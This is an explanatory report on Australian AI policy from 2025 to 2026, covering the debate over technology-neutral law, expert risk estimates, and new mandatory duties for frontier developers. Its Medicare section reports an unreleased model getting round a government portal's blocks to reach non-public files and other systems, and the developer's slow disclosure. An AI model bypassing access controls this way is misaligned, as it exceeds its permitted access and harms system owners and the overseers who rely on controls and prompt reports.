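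Some academics agreed with the government's decision. In the Science Media Centre's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025), Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School said building on existing law helps avoid the gaps and overlaps that often come with law for new technology. Javaan Chahl, an engineer at the University of South Australia, said it was almost impossible to define AI precisely enough for a court without including ordinary software. Technology-neutral law avoids that problem. However, the European Union has legislated a definition of AI, and the Human Technology Institute suggested adopting a similar one.

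### Acting before the harm

Digital Rights Watch (2025), in its media release *National AI Plan*, objected that the government was unwilling to regulate AI systems "before they harm people". Its examples of harm were race and gender bias in healthcare software, chatbots that encourage suicide or delusion, fake sexual images and disinformation. It wanted separate legislation, and regulators with the money and power to step in early. Its head of policy, Tom Sulston, called risk plans, testing and transparency to third parties basic demands for any technology company.

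Joseph Mitchell, an assistant secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), made a similar complaint about workplaces, telling Middleton in August 2026 that workers needed more regulation to keep them safe. The ACTU wanted people to have a say in how technology changes their lives, their existing rights to be protected, and workers to share in the benefits.

The shop workers' union, the Shop, Distributive and Allied Employees Association, gave the example of a supermarket employee with thirty years' experience who received a written warning for scanning products inaccurately at the checkout. The warning was based on alerts from an AI monitoring system, and a final warning followed. The employer had not told the employee what error rate was acceptable, how it had set that rate, how the alerts were checked, or what would trigger discipline. The union added that the employee was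 more accurate than robots in large distribution centres are advertised to be, but this comparison is weak because the robots do different work. The account comes only from the union.

The stronger complaint is that the employee could not test the evidence. The guardrails on notice, human oversight and challenging outcomes addressed this, and they would probably have applied because the monitoring threatened someone's livelihood. Unfair-dismissal law helps only after the employer has dismissed the worker. But Parliament could address this without an AI Act, by amending workplace law to make employers explain and verify any automated measure of performance, whatever software produced it.

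Charlton had named surveillance of workers as a harm, but he did not propose a rule of this kind. Instead, a national review of work health and safety law was considering AI, and in April 2026 the employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, set up a formal forum with unions and employers. The Australian Government cited advice that the largest effects on jobs were at least a decade away. That advice was based on the abilities of GPT-4, a 2023 model, and AI systems had become far more capable by the time the government published its response.

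The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* makes the best argument against general duties of prevention. The centre, part of an American think tank that favours light regulation, argued in October 2024 that a duty to test AI means little until the government says what the tests are for. A court might need to know whether software is biased, while a power company might need to know whether it is reliable. Without separate aims for each sector, firms might spend money on generic tests that miss the real danger. This is a fair criticism of the guardrails as drafted, and also a reason to have sector regulators write the tests, which one of the government's three legal options in 2024 would have allowed.

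The centre also cited Robodebt, the automated scheme that sent Australians more than 700,000 welfare debt notices from 2016, of which 470,000 were wrong. The centre blamed bad administration and a lack of legal review, not the algorithm. That is largely right, and a law limited to AI might not have covered Robodebt, which worked by matching and averaging income data. But Robodebt was already unlawful under existing law, which did not prevent the false notices. After a royal commission, the government agreed to write a technology-neutral framework for its agencies' automated decisions, with safeguards and transparency requirements. It was still developing the framework in March 2026.

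On prevention, Charlton replied that the government would legislate when it saw real risks. The digital duty of care would go further by requiring companies to look for the risks themselves. For ordinary high-risk uses that are not online services, such as hiring software, he offered no equivalent of the duty to test before sale.

### Models that belong to no sector

In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared using technology-neutral law for AI agents to regulating drones with road rules. Some of the rules apply, but they don't cover most of the risks. Good Ancestors tried to identify the AI risks that technology-neutral law doesn't cover.

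In 2025 Good Ancestors asked 64 experts in fields including AI, public policy, security and law to assess five threats from general-purpose AI. The experts estimated how likely each threat was to cause serious harm in Australia within five years (more than nine deaths or $20 million in damage) and how bad the harm would be. Their first priority was models that give more people access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. They put the chance of serious harm from such models at 40 to 50 per cent, and expected 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage a year if it happened (The Strategist, *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps*, 2025). They put the chance of serious harm from a developer losing control of an AI system lower, at 10 to 20 per cent, but the median expert expected that harm to be catastrophic,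 with more than 1,000 deaths or over $20 billion in damage (Good Ancestors, *Horizon 2*, 2025).

These probabilities are opinions about events with little or no track record, and an advocacy group collected them. The experts' view of Australia's defences is easier to check. Depending on the threat, 78 to 93 per cent of them rated current government measures inadequate. Greg Sadler, the lead author, accepted that the TGA should handle AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator AI in aircraft. But in *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), published by Australians for AI Safety, a campaign that Good Ancestors helps to organise, he complained that nobody was in charge of general-purpose models. The campaign concluded that both sides of the argument within Labor were partly right, because existing regulators could manage many of the risks but general-purpose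 models needed something new.

Sadler also argued that duties should fall on whoever can control the risk. An Australian hospital or bank that buys a model cannot retrain it, and he compared making buyers responsible for a model's internal faults to telling motorists to fit their own airbags. Sector regulators mostly supervise the hospital or the bank, so relying on them puts the duty for these faults on the wrong party.

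Good Ancestors therefore proposed an AI Act narrower than the 2024 guardrails. Developers would have to publish a safety framework and, for each model, a scorecard of its capabilities and risks. A regulator or minister could require developers and deployers to follow recognised international standards. Models that anyone can download and modify would need stronger safeguards because developers cannot recall them.

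The power to adopt standards addresses the objection that an Act would soon be out of date. Ayres told ABC News that he was "yet to be persuaded" that an Act written in 2026 would meet the challenges of 2027, and Charlton had said much the same in February. Under the Good Ancestors proposal, parliament would legislate once and the regulator would adopt new standards as they appeared, much as Australia does in aviation and telecommunications. Charlton also made the aviation comparison in July but did not discuss this kind of law.

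The harder problem is that Australia has little influence over AI, as Bello y Villarino and Fraser conceded. The Center for Data Innovation said that European rules had led companies to delay or withhold new models there. A duty to publish safety documents carries less of that risk, because the leading developers already publish some. It would matter most for information that companies do not disclose voluntarily. The charity Good Ancestors pointed out in *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) that companies often do not publish test results, and that their testing methods are not standardised.

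That submission concerned a government proposal to extend existing law to this kind of risk. The proposed changes to the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act would let a minister restrict a risky supplier across a whole sector, such as energy or water. Good Ancestors supported the change, which could apply to a general-purpose model built into both power grids and water systems. But it argued that the minister could not judge which models were dangerous without information that only developers hold. It asked for compulsory disclosure and an AI incident reporting system, which could begin as a voluntary scheme inside an existing agency. The power would also be limited to critical infrastructure, so it would not cover a member of the public who used a chatbot to plan an attack.

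Charlton responded to concerns about frontier models by pointing to the AI Safety Institute, which critics thought was too small and had too few powers. Weatherall compared its budget of $29.4 million over four years with about $460 million for its British counterpart, $50 million over five years in Canada and $11 million a year in Singapore. Per person, Australia spends about as much as Canada and far less than Britain or Singapore.

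The institute's budget is also only part of the cost. If every regulator takes responsibility for AI, each will need staff who understand it. Bello y Villarino and Fraser wrote that this would take money and more coordination between agencies than Australia had yet seen. In its March 2026 response to the Senate, the government gave a figure for the institute but none for the regulators it would advise.

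## The government's turn to mandatory standards in 2026

In its March 2026 reply to the Senate inquiry, the Australian Government still treated existing laws as the foundation of its AI policy. By November it was promising a new statute and a new regulator for the companies that build the most capable models. Albanese had started to move towards mandatory rules in July. In September his government learned that an OpenAI model had got into a Medicare data portal, and about eight weeks later he announced the regulator.

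### The July standards

On 15 July, eight days after Charlton spoke to the AI Safety Forum, he, Albanese and Ayres used *AI in Australia's interests* to announce a set of Australian Standards for AI. They expected the prime minister to discuss the standards with state and territory leaders in August, and parliament to make them law early in 2027. An Office of AI also opened on 15 July in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) to put the standards into effect.

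Most of the announcement concerned data centres. Companies that run large ones would be legally required to underwrite their own new power supply and pay their full share of connection costs. They would also have to cut their power use when the grid needed it and use as little water as possible. Albanese and the two ministers also promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. They said much less about AI model safety, and put no duty on frontier developers to test a model or report its misbehaviour.

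In June, Charlton had praised the government's expectations of data centre developers, which the July standards would make binding. In the announcement he called for "a clear and enforceable social licence for AI". A social licence is usually the public's informal acceptance of an industry, which nobody can enforce, so the phrase makes sense only if the government writes the conditions of that acceptance into law. This goes further than his June argument about trust, because it implies that reassuring the public depends on binding companies by law.

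On 20 July ministers listed their consumer safety priorities. Most would strengthen existing law, and they included the digital duty of care that Kate Chaney had wanted sooner. So the government was planning an AI-specific statute for data centres while continuing to rely on existing law for consumers.

### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines visited the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for data about Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model got round the website's blocks and reached non-public files, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting, adds that the model also got into three other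 systems.

The breach did little direct harm. Albanese said the model had obtained no personal details, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the data was aggregated and had since become public. OpenAI's handling of the breach caused more anger. The company found out in August but did not tell the government until mid-September, when it wrote to a generic inbox that staff check only once a day (The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026)). OpenAI apologised publicly on 29 September, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to a parliamentary inquiry.

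After the breach, experts called for urgent regulation in The Nightly's *'Science fiction'* (2026). Grattan (2026), in *When rogue AI agent 'scaled a fence', it reinforced Albanese's case*, judged that the breach had strengthened the prime minister's argument for tough guardrails. Albanese had already spoken in July of a more interventionist policy, citing national security and the difficulty of managing a technology that changes so fast (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*).

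The breach also tested the claim that existing law is sufficient. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report, reported that it was unclear whether anyone had broken an Australian law. Several Australian AI experts wanted the government to prosecute OpenAI, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company will not face criminal penalties. When a journalist asked Albanese whether this was because OpenAI had technically broken no law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

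The likely difficulty is intent, because a technology-neutral law against breaking into computers is hard to apply when a program breaks in and nobody at the company meant it to. OpenAI said the breach was unintentional. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be "an argument that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". If the law fell short on intent, the breach is a better example of a gap than most that the government's critics had offered, because existing law may forbid the conduct and still hold nobody responsible for it.

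No agency was responsible for receiving reports of the breach either. The AI Safety Institute, which had opened sixteen days before the breach, could not require developers to report anything.

### The review

On 24 September the government ordered a rapid review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked whether existing laws and arrangements were "fit-for purpose" for a cyber incident involving AI, and specifically whether current offences, penalties and enforcement were enough to deter one. Husic's department had considered a broader version of this question in 2024 and concluded that existing laws and arrangements were not fit for purpose.

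PM&C led the review with several other agencies, including the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, which runs the portal. The government was therefore largely reviewing itself. The government published the recommendations on 10 November but withheld the full report, apparently for national security reasons. Marles said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". Outsiders cannot check his claim or see why the reviewers thought the law might need to change.

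The government accepted all 18 recommendations, as Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported. Some of them commit it to very little. One is to "consider" compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, within a set time. Under another, officials would consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and a new offence for a company whose model does harm and which "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". To prove that offence, prosecutors would have to show only that the company had been careless about its model, not that it intended harm.

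### The duties announced in November

Albanese went further than the recommendations on the day he released them. He said the Australian Standards for AI would also cover safety, and that a new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties". Frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia would have six duties:

- keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and deployment;
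- identify and manage the serious risks of their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- comply with updated standards as the technology changes.

The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations, according to Information Age. Albanese called Australia a "first mover", which is doubtful for these duties because the European Union's AI Act already requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, secure them and report serious incidents.

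| | 2024 guardrails | 2026 duties |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Developers and deployers, including an employer that buys hiring software | Frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia |
| What triggers them | A high-risk use, or the development of a general-purpose model | The development of a frontier model, whatever people use it for |
| What they require | Ten guardrails, including testing, notice, human oversight, a way to challenge outcomes, and certification before sale | Six duties, including security controls, independent evaluation and rapid notice of incidents |
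| Who enforces them | Existing regulators or a new one, depending on the legal option | A new AI safety regulator, with the AI Safety Institute as tester |

The 2026 plan places no duties on the employer with the CV scanner, or on the firm that sells the scanner unless that firm also builds frontier models. The plan's six duties would give a rejected applicant no right to learn that software had helped to make the decision, to have a person review that decision or to complain. Those protections were central to Husic's proposal.

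The government has returned to mandatory rules for developers of general-purpose models, an idea it dropped in 2025. The new duties treat the largest models as inherently high-risk, an approach the Productivity Commission objected to. OpenAI is an obvious target of the duties, which most closely resemble the narrow AI Act that Good Ancestors proposed.

The 2026 duty requires developers to report incidents to the government, whereas under the guardrails a business that used an AI system would have reported failures to the developer. That earlier arrangement would not clearly have obliged OpenAI to tell the government about the portal. Had the 2026 duty been in force, OpenAI's delay of several weeks would almost certainly have breached it.

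It is harder to know whether the other duties would have prevented the breach. OpenAI was still training the model, so an evaluation just before release would have come too late. The duty to maintain security controls during development fits the case better, but an American company developed the model, and enforcing the duty abroad will depend on how parliament drafts it. Albanese did not directly answer when journalists asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed law. The government's main leverage over a foreign developer is access to the Australian market. That should work on OpenAI, which has customers in Australia and is involved in a large data centre near Sydney. It would work less well on a company that does no business in Australia but publishes models for anyone to download.

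The government has not set the size of the penalties or estimated what compliance would cost, EconoTimes reported. It defines frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability, so a company just behind the leaders cannot tell whether the law would cover it. The government also has not said how fast "rapid" notification must be. The bill is due in parliament in 2027, after more consultation, but has no fixed date.

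The government will also have to reconcile the penalties with another recommendation it accepted. The reviewers asked for options to protect developers who disclose incidents and near misses, similar to existing limits on how agencies may use such information. A company that reports promptly may be giving the regulator evidence against itself, so without some protection it has a reason to decide that an incident was too minor to report. Too much protection, however, would leave the penalties with little effect.

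### Responses to the plan

OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation and was examining the recommendations and proposed safety measures. The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubted that fines would change the behaviour of such rich companies, and wanted the people who run them to be criminally liable. As the reviewers described it, the proposed offence of failing to prevent harm would apply to the company, not to the people who run it.

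The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would do the testing. "Where are those people in the plan?" said its chief executive, Prins Ralson. The government set the AI Safety Institute's budget of about $30 million when it expected the institute only to run tests and give advice. Evaluating every frontier developer's models rigorously enough to defend a penalty that a company contests is a much bigger job.

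Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but told the Australian Financial Review that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. She wanted developers to train their models in Australia, and named copyright licensing as the main barrier. Her argument has some merit, since a regulator can more easily inspect a company whose computers are in the country. But the same bill is supposed to protect artists' control over how their work is used, so the government may have to choose between gaining more influence over developers and keeping the promise it made to artists in July.

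The plan does little for the unions because the six duties apply only to developers. The shop workers' example, an employee disciplined on the basis of AI monitoring, concerns an employer's use of software. Chaney's digital duty of care is proceeding separately.

### A central authority after all?

In February Charlton defended the absence of a central AI authority. Nine months later the government announced one for frontier companies. Albanese, Marles and Burke presented the plan. The reports by ABC News, The Straits Times and Xinhua contain no comment from Charlton, so they don't show how he reconciles his earlier position with the plan.

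He could do so without much difficulty. He had objected to an agency that would follow AI into every other regulator's field. The new body would duplicate little work, because it would supervise a small group of companies that no existing agency supervises as developers of AI models. In the terms he used in Parramatta, frontier developers are a vertical even if AI is "a horizontal". The duty to comply with updated standards also addresses his worry that an AI Act would be out of date as soon as it passed.

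The risk of abdication is harder to dismiss. The largest developers also run the chatbots that people consult about their health, money and legal problems. If a frontier company's chatbot started giving dangerous advice about medicines, the Therapeutic Goods Administration and the frontier regulator might each assume the other was responsible. Charlton predicted this kind of confusion. The legislation could prevent it by stating which agency leads, but the government has not yet published any rule for dividing the work.

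Charlton had also said that the government would legislate when it saw real risks, and had defended having no AI Act only "up to this point". The breach gave ministers a real incident and a plausible gap in the law, but it explains only part of what they announced. A reporting rule and a change to the criminal law would have dealt with most of what went wrong in June. Independent evaluation and published safety frameworks target harms that have not happened yet, and the case for them is the argument Charlton made in a July speech for acting on frontier AI before the evidence is complete. The regulator is more consistent with that speech than with his promise in May to wait for real risks.

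The turn to mandatory standards fits Charlton's warning about unpredictable government least well. Ministers proposed binding duties for general-purpose models in September 2024, dropped them in December 2025 and announced a new set eleven months later. Few companies build frontier models, so the direct effect of these reversals is limited. But an Australian firm deciding whether to build its business on one of those models now has to guess which duties will apply to its supplier, and whether the government will later extend them to firms like itself.
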